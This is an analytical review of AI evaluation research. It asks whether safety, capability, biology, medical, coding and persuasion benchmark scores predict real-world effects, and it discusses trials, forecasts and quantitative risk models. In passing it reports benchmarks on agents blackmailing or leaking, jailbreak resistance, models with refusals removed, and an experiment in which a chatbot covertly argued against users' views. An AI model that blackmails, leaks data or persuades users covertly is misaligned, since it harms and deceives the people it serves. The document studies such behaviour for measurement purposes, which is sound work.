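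This is good evidence that the tests agree for some reason other than general knowledge. But both score compliance with harmful requests, so they partly measure the same behaviour. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks, again controlling for knowledge, was only 0.13. By the formula for two links, correlations of 0.72 and 0.13 mean that the correlation between resisting jailbreaks and avoiding blackmail and leaks could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.78. An evaluator therefore couldn't infer from the 0.72 correlation that models which resist jailbreaks also behave well when nobody asks them to do harm.

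AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent model can get a good safety score. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score. It was also the worst at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, where models label records of agents' actions safe or unsafe. It labelled only 4% of the harmless records safe.

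R-Judge's main measure, F1, does not directly count the harmless records that a model correctly labels safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than 5 of the 21 models with valid results.

Wang and colleagues nearly reported a trade-off that disappeared when they included more models. Across their first seven models, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64 with the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model judged safe. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

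In a larger set of 41 models, those with similar knowledge scores often differed in safety depending on their developer. With knowledge scores adjusted for, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking ranks and more than half in jailbreak ranks. There were few models per developer, and Wang and colleagues don't treat the differences as causal. Still, these differences, which a capability index can't show, are what we would expect if developers' choices shape these behaviours.

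### The same answers under five scorers

A safety score depends on both the prompts and the method of judging the answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two using five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies. They collected one answer from each of 13 open models to every prompt in the five benchmarks, then graded each answer with all five scoring methods. Because the methods were applied to the same answers, any disagreement between the grades came from the scoring.

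The ForbiddenQuestions scorer labelled 97% of answers to its own prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers labelled between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the scorer generally moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points compared with 9.9. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because it covers only 13 models.

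Different thresholds don't necessarily change the order of models, so the study also compared rankings. The comparison excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because that scorer barely distinguished between models. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two models modified to remove their refusals always ranked among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions depending on the prompts and scorer.

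Agreement also depended on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

These are average rank correlations across models. The first column shows how closely scores for one kind of harm correlate between benchmarks, and the second shows how closely they correlate with scores for other harms in the same benchmark. If privacy scores measured a distinct attitude to privacy, the first number should be higher than the second. It is much lower, so a model's privacy score on one benchmark is a better predictor of its fraud or malware score there than of its privacy score on another benchmark.

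The 0.84 for fraud is strong agreement, but it is only slightly above the 0.81. The agreement may mainly reflect which models refuse harmful requests in general. Including models with their refusals removed probably increased it, because almost any safety test will rank those models near the bottom.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers disagreed most over borderline answers, such as an explanation of how a data breach exposes private information. Some scorers penalise any substantive explanation, while others penalise only instructions that someone could act on. The benchmarks' categories also match only by name, so two benchmarks' privacy prompts may ask about different things.

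### Several behaviours in one number

Even a single dataset can mix behaviours that don't rise and fall together. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard with 81 models, to look for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the leaderboard's datasets seemed to target that tendency. On three, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%.

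Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and tried to predict them from the rest. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text predicted the hidden results better than any statistical model with a single ability. The advantage shrank when the copyright items were removed but didn't disappear. Whether a language model reproduces a copyrighted text depends heavily on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising danger.

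The three abilities were still related. Copyright correlated with direct requests at 0.45, and direct requests correlated with embedded ones at 0.79. Given those two correlations, the one between copyright and embedded requests could have been anywhere from −0.20 to 0.91. It was estimated at 0.60, so it was also positive. It was higher than the 0.35 that multiplying the two would suggest, presumably because some general tendency to refuse affects all three.

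Developers also looked more different under the single score than under finer scores. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal, the two groups still passed 13 of the 398 items at different rates. When they matched models on each of the three abilities, only one such item remained. The finer matching could have hidden some real differences, because it relied on the same items being tested.

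In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) examined how far a combined safety score would carry over to other tests and set-ups. The experiment covered six models, four safety benchmarks and four set-ups: the model alone and three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies). Gringras estimated a generalisability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between models rather than the particular benchmarks and scaffolds.

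The estimate of generalisability was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as finding almost no generalisability, but the October 2026 version doesn't settle the question. The estimate uses only five models because a sixth had no valid results on the sycophancy test. If 0.25 is right, the combined score's correlation with any independently measured target can be at most √0.25, or 0.5, by Spearman's attenuation formula. At the top of the interval, the limit would be 0.94.

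The main obstacle to comparing models was that they did well on some benchmarks and badly on others, which accounted for 59% of the variation in the analysis. The test set-up could also reverse a comparison between models. On the same sycophancy questions, a scaffold that split up the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing a question on. In a separate experiment, changing from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different grading methods.

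### Thirteen teams and eleven tasks

All these comparisons involve models that differ in many ways, but a 2025 competition compared systems that were much more alike. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to build agents for maintaining industrial equipment. Every team had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B. In one track, teams could change only how the agent planned its work, and in the other only how it carried out a plan. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden tasks involving unfamiliar kinds of equipment.

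In the execution track, public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of −0.13 across 13 of the 149 registered teams. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance, but the approximate 95% interval, from −0.64 to 0.45, is too wide to support that conclusion. In the planning track, the correlation across 20 teams was 0.69, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.87.

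The public test also had only 11 tasks, and the 13 teams got only five different scores. The public leader in execution fell from 73% to 45%, or from 8 tasks to 5. If a system's true success rate is about 55%, its score on 11 tasks has a standard error of 15 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 21. A drop of 27 points is therefore not surprising. The competition is a better illustration of how poorly a short test separates similar systems than of a leaderboard that ranks worse systems higher.

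### Large gaps and small ones

How useful a correlation is for choosing between two models depends on how far apart they are. Suppose scores on two tests are jointly normal across models, with correlation r. If one model leads another by d standard deviations on the first test, then:

chance that it also leads on the second = Φ(rd / √[2(1 − r²)])

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table applies the formula to three correlations from this section, treating the rank correlations as ordinary ones.

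| Correlation between the tests | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (fraud, two safety benchmarks) | 59% | 86% | 99% |
| 0.73 (two typical capability benchmarks) | 56% | 77% | 93% |
| 0.29 (privacy, two safety benchmarks) | 52% | 58% | 67% |

Cross-model data can therefore support a ranking of very different models, at least on tests that correlate as strongly as capability benchmarks do. If one model is two standard deviations ahead of another on one capability benchmark, it will almost certainly be ahead on a second. When two models have nearly equal scores on one test, even a correlation of 0.84 predicts which will do better on the other only slightly better than chance, and developers and customers usually have to choose between models that close. A ranking of existing models also doesn't show whether a change that raises one model's score would make that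 model safer.

The table compares tests with other tests. The same formula would work for a real-world target, but only if someone had measured that target across enough models to estimate r. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a position paper that draws on the same industrial benchmark as the competition, argues for judging agent leaderboards by how well they predict later results. It specifies an experiment to test this, but its authors haven't yet run it and have no data connecting rankings to how agents perform once companies deploy them.

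## From test scores to effects in use

Some researchers have measured what happens when people use AI systems that score well on tests. Most ran randomised trials, which estimate the average effect of having access to such a system.

An average effect and a correlation across models are different quantities, and either can be large without the other. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on a test and raise novices' success by 0, 1 and 2 percentage points. The correlation between score and effect is 1, but a trial of the middle model would probably miss its effect. If all three raised success by 20 points, any reasonably large trial would detect the effect, but a higher score wouldn't mean a more helpful model.

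A trial can still test the conclusion that people draw from a chain of correlations. If a model outscores experts and people infer that it will make novices much more successful, a trial can show whether it does. But neither result would prove whether scores and effects are correlated.

### Novices at a desk and in a laboratory

In biology, the same models appear at several points in the chain. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices could use o3, among other models, in both the desk study by Zhang and colleagues and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

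Models greatly improved novices' scores on the test problems. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet and 22.2% for experts. Across all eight sets of problems, Zhang and colleagues report a fourfold gain in accuracy, or more exactly 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 seems to be one too. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half.

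The link between a model's own score and a novice's answers held, but novices with models scored lower than the best model alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone and novices with models scored 25%. On another test, LAB-Bench, the figures were 61% and 42%. Models brought no improvement on only one set of problems, a long virology exercise for which every participant had received the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of the models' value lay in finding the right information. Only ten people did the multiple-choice and written problems, alternating between working with and without models, so the results are stronger evidence about performance across questions than across different kinds of novice.

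In the laboratory trial, the 153 novices had eight weeks to work out for themselves how to do five tasks, three of which formed the core workflow, modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, gives the success rates:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
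| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main result, in which four people succeeded with models and five without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher rates, about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

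If success on each core task were independent, multiplying the success rates would give the share of participants expected to finish them all, about 2% with models and 1% without. The actual shares were several times higher, so people who succeeded at one task must have tended to succeed at the others. Because so few people finished, the comparison between the groups depends heavily on which one happened to get the most able participants.

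The trial is more informative about large effects. If models had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16 in the laboratory too, about 23% of the group with models would have finished the core workflow. That is well above the interval's upper limit, which corresponds to about 17%. An effect at the low end of the desk study's range would have meant about 16%, which the trial can't exclude.

Hong and colleagues got a less noisy estimate by pooling all five tasks. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that models multiply the chance of success by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Participants with models also got further before they failed. They were ahead at all but one of the intermediate steps that the researchers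 tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

On this evidence, the link from good answers to finished laboratory work is much weaker than the previous link, though probably not absent. Earlier studies don't settle the question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a similar comparison in a small pilot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants that found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4, but the evaluation tested written plans, not laboratory work.

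The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has reported larger benefits in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Transformer summarises in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Non-experts with models were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus, and novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first result concerns a plan, which is one link before a finished experiment. The second doesn't by itself show that the model was why the novices succeeded, since some of Active Site's participants finished hard tasks without one.

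### Unskilled hands or bad advice

One explanation for the gap between desk and laboratory is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a newer benchmark on real laboratory protocols, gives this explanation some support, because models did comparatively well at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion and worse where the answer depended on an expert's sense of the most likely or best approach. A report by Google and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), found that professional researchers also get less help from AI in the laboratory than in the rest of their work.

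But the results across the trial's tasks don't fit an explanation based on tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for novices because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. More than half the participants managed it without a model, and models seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA depends more on decisions made at a computer, but the group with models did slightly worse at it.

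In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined what went wrong in that task. They and a colleague read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, the kind of problem a model ought to be able to solve. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 participants who had models as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested several wrong ones and went on to use those.

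| Stage | Participants with models |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 56 people who were ready for the hands-on stage, 12 (21%) got through it. Those 12 were 41% of the 29 who had made the right choices. If all 60 had made the right choices and then done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since people who can spot bad advice may also be better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice, especially in response to poor prompts. They also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the most consequential mistakes.

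Part of the failure therefore came before the lab work, when novices put vague questions to a model that does well on expert-written ones. But the reanalysis covers only the group with models, so it can't show how much better they would have done with clearer questions than the internet group, 18% of whom assembled the DNA without a model.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so a lack of practice offers little protection. Their argument is about what misuse requires, and it would hold even if tacit knowledge fully explained the trial's results. They and Rodriguez work with SecureBio, which has some stake in whether tests like its own matter.

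### Patients and radiologists

With medical chatbots, performance drops even more sharply when people use the model than when it is tested alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three chatbots, and a control group could use whatever they would normally use at home.

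The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35% of cases. They did no better than the control group at this or at choosing where to seek help.

In the conversations, users often left out details that mattered, and when a chatbot did mention the right condition, they often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Bean and colleagues also tried two common substitutes for testing with real users: scores on medical exam questions and conversations with simulated patients. Neither predicted the failures they saw with real people.

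Medical knowledge did not translate into help for users here, at least with these three chatbots, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3. Three chatbots are too few to show whether higher exam scores go with more help. The participants were also acting out a description. People who are actually ill know more about their symptoms than a paragraph contains, and have more reason to keep asking questions.

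In breast cancer screening, the users are radiologists and the system has a fixed place in their work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and rated the risk, which determined whether one or two of them read the images.

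| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI produced no more false alarms than screening without it, so the link from a system that reads images well to radiologists who find more cancers held. The next link is less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings tend to be more dangerous, and they include those that the screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% fewer to 18% more.

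The sensitivity figures make this look better than it is. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers in the table, so finding more raises it even if the number missed stays the same. With AI, screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Some of the extra 76 might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some may never have caused harm. Detection is a surrogate for survival, as tumour response is in drug trials, so researchers would have to follow the women for many more years to learn whether they live longer.

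### Code that passes tests and code that saves time

Coding benchmarks usually check whether a program passes automated tests. People hope that a model that scores well will write code that a software project would accept, and that developers will get more done as a result. METR has examined both links.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR measured effects in use directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

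The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Anyone who used their opinions as a proxy for productivity would have concluded that AI sped them up, when it had slowed them down.

Those tools already did well on coding benchmarks, so a high score didn't guarantee a gain for these developers. But the developers knew their projects better than almost anyone, and the projects had high standards that were mostly unwritten. The result doesn't show what would happen with beginners, unfamiliar code or later tools.

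*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that in METR's follow-up, developers who returned from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. Finding people willing to be in the control group gets harder as the tools improve. METR considered the data too unreliable to measure the speed-up, but thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier.

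For the first link, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a METR study in which four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in public projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already merged, meaning added to their code, and accepted only 68% of those. After adjustment for this strictness, the acceptance rate for the agents' patches was about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automated tests. Roughly half the agents' patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

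Newer models did better on both measures, although acceptance seemed to rise more slowly. So the benchmark ranked the models reasonably well but was a poor guide to how much of their work a project could use. A correlation across models can't reveal this second problem, because the correlation would be the same if every score were 24 points lower. The comparison is also a little unfair to the agents, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer whose patch is rejected normally gets comments and tries again.

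*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, addresses this weakness by grading code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1%. If its grades are accurate, the benchmark removes one link from the chain. The other link, from acceptable code to time saved, still has to be measured with developers, because they spend time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results no matter how good the final patch is.

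### One conversation or eight weeks

Persuasion is easier to measure than laboratory skill, because researchers can ask thousands of people for their opinions before and after a conversation. A change of opinion in a survey is still a proxy for behavior, because people may say they agree and then do nothing.

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The link from winning an argument to changing what people do held in this case. But people can donate on the spot, and the result may not carry over to voting months later, after they have also heard from the other side.

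Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested a different extension, from open to covert persuasion, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 points.

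The experiment shows that the effect of one open conversation is a bad basis for predicting this kind of covert influence. Somebody who knew only the second figure might have expected eight weeks to have a far larger effect than one conversation. But the two conditions differ in more than length, since an openly persuasive chatbot can spend the whole conversation on its case, while the covert one had to wait for the subject to come up. The experiment therefore does not show whether the secrecy, the small amount of argument or the passage of time was responsible. It also covered only one policy, and people may be easier to persuade on subjects they care less about.

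### Users, models and time

Lack of skill in using AI explains some of these results better than others. It fits the medical chatbots and the desk study in biology, where models alone often beat the people using them. It also fits the mammography trial, where trained users didn't have to decide what to ask. The laboratory evidence is mixed. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, which a model could have used to check their work. But participants who uploaded more pictures were not clearly more successful at growing cells. METR's developers also lost time despite their programming skill.

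The age of the models matters more for the disappointing results than for the successes. The medical chatbots, the laboratory trial and the first developer study all used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. The results of METR's follow-up shifted in the direction one would expect from better tools. In biology, the evidence that newer models would do better is still indirect, because it comes from testing them on problems that older models had failed to solve. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described wet-lab trials with more advanced models as future work.

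Trials may also understate what people will eventually do with the same models. METR's essay on the laboratory trial points out that people can be slow to learn how to use a model well, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Somebody with a strong motive might also try harder than a student paid by the hour. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be outside it, and nobody knows which differences have the larger effect. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks, and gave participants models without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions.

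Before the results came out, 77 forecasters and experts had in effect tried to work out the chain in their heads. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked them how many novices would finish the core workflow:

| Group | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17), median forecast | 40% | 30% |
| All respondents (77), median forecast | 27% | 12% |
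| People with a strong forecasting record (30), median forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. They overestimated the novices even more than they overestimated the models, which suggests that the mistake wasn't only about AI. After seeing the results, the respondents expected that if the study were repeated, 7% of novices using 2026 models would finish the workflow, rising to 11% in 2030.

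Parry and colleagues also asked about the last link, from success in a laboratory trial to actual harm. Respondents gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They would raise it to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. In their judgement, then, even a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only about double the risk. That estimate can't be tested in a trial, and the same people had just overestimated a much simpler outcome.

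## How risk assessments use benchmark scores

The forecasters had to guess how much a laboratory result should change their estimate of harm. Developers face a similar problem with every new model, but they usually have benchmark scores and no trial. They can use three different arguments to draw a conclusion about risk from a score, and people often fail to distinguish them.

A necessity argument is that a model can't help cause a harm if it lacks a skill the help would require. The argument doesn't depend on a correlation between scores and harm. But it holds only if the skill is necessary and the test would reveal the skill in a model that has it.

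A correlation argument is the claim that models with higher scores are more dangerous. It depends on a positive correlation between score and harm, which a chain of proxies often doesn't guarantee. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show at what score a model becomes too dangerous.

A causal model breaks the path from capability to harm into steps, estimates each one and multiplies the estimates. The result is an estimated amount of harm, which a regulator could compare with a limit.

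Confusion arises mostly when a model passes a test that earlier models failed. Winning an Olympic swimming medal requires being able to swim, but most people who can swim will never win one. Likewise, if a model passes a virology test, assessors can no longer call it safe on the grounds that it lacks the knowledge, but passing doesn't show that it is dangerous.

### What a score below the experts' could rule out

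Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial with novices, applies this reasoning to biology tests in an essay for METR. Until recently, models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, and companies used this to help rule out risk. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so their scores are no longer clear evidence against risk. High scores aren't clear evidence of risk either, because the models in the trial had no significant effect on how many novices finished the core workflow.

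The argument had a gap even before models matched experts. A score of 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test would have been below the experts' 22% but well above the 5% that novices scored with only the internet. It would have been reassuring only if the harm required expert-level knowledge.

A low score can also be misleading if the model refuses questions it could answer, or if the tester leaves out tools that a malicious user would provide. Some skills may not be on the test at all. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The researchers found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The six benchmarks were mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers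 left out coding benchmarks, so the result doesn't cover the specialised tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities.

### A trial every six months

Trials with people could fill the gap, but they are too slow to run for each model. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. Righetti therefore proposes that developers keep using benchmarks for each release, while a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, checks what the scores mean.

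Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to laboratory trials than money. The laboratory trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can spread a benchmark's cost by rerunning it on every new model, but Righetti points out that models tend to beat new benchmarks within months, after which the benchmarks lose much of their value for ruling out risk.

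Such trials could in principle supply the missing correlation between scores and effects on novices. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants have joined. But if each participant uses only one model, every added model makes the groups smaller, and 153 people were already too few for two groups. Two trials a year with four new models each would take two and a half years to cover 20 models, and by then the first would be obsolete. The trials would probably be more useful as regular checks on how much current models help.

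The proposal accepts some extra risk between trials, so it depends on releases being reversible. If a trial shows that a model helps novices more than expected from its benchmark scores, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on one whose weights anyone can download. Righetti also excludes cases where the possible harm before the next trial is intolerable. Even for a reversible release, the safeguards have to be ready by the time the result arrives, and recent filters for weapons-related questions probably took months to develop.

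### From hacking tests to an annual loss

The organisation SaferAI has published a causal model for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the product of how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the chance that the sequence is completed, and the resulting harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to nine kinds of attack. In its most detailed example, criminals break into a small or medium-sized business, copy its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

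They start with a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help:

10 criminal groups × 200 attacks a year each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million damage ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as entering the network, gaining administrator rights and encrypting the files. Each is the chance for an attacker who has completed the previous step. This condition matters because people who succeed at one step are often better at the next, as the novices in the laboratory trial were.

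The researchers next chose two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and selected five. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each quantity in the ransomware model would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers.

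This is where the model assumes correlations. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect benchmark scores to any of these quantities. Some of their reasons for pairing a quantity with a benchmark are much better than others:

| Quantity | Benchmark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering the network | BountyBench | Some tasks involve breaking into public-facing software |
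| Chance of spreading through it | Cybench | Neither benchmark fits well, but a few Cybench tasks involve several servers |
| Number of criminal groups | BountyBench | The researchers expect it to correlate with skill at the early steps |
| Size of the ransom | Cybench | Probably not closely related to either, though better encryption might affect negotiations |

An attacker who can break into software on a test can plausibly do so elsewhere. The connection between hacking puzzles and ransom payments is far weaker, but the model multiplies both estimates into the same total. SaferAI's earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered only the chance of successfully creating malware, which experts put at 25% without AI and 30% to 35% with the models of the time.

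The researchers fit a probability distribution to each expert's range for each quantity so that the final estimate reflects the experts' uncertainty. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's distributions and multiplies the values, repeating this many times. Taking all the values in a round from one expert preserves the tendency of some experts to give high estimates throughout. Suppose one expert gives two steps a 20% chance each and another gives them 80% each. Their overall estimates are 4% and 64%, which average 34%. Averaging their answers at each step before multiplying would give only 25%.

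For the ransomware example, the simulation gave these annual losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves even the hardest tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. The most likely loss less than doubles from the first row to the second. The comparison between rows may be more reliable than either row alone, since much of the uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the damage per attack, affects both.

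The figures in the table come from simulated experts, five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team used them because collecting estimates from people takes weeks or months. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

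In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 reduces the expected damage. This is partly because they often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline, which removed some of the rare, very large losses that raise an average. The apparent effect of AI can therefore depend on how the estimators treat extreme outcomes.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they don't model how defenders would respond. Writing the steps down lets critics dispute a particular one. If the model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, researchers could look for the faulty estimate. This check works for common crimes such as ransomware, but for a rare catastrophe the evidence might come too late.

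### Refusal rates and real requests

Yu and colleagues, in their survey of safety benchmarks, offer a much simpler translation from a score to what happens in use:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column here is the result of applying their formula to their figures.

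| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

For the last two categories, Yu and colleagues give about 11,500 and 1,200 instead. Swapping the two categories' shares of real requests produces these figures, so the published table probably contains a mix-up. Correcting it changes which category comes first, but not their main point that categories with similar refusal rates can have exposures that differ by a factor of hundreds.

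The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts in the same category. That is doubtful, since a benchmark prompt about violence may ask for help with an attack, while a real user may be asking about a film. The formula also only counts answers, so an evaluator still has to estimate how much harm an answer does. And within one category, it multiplies every model's rate of answering by the same share, so it can't correct a benchmark that ranks models in the wrong order.

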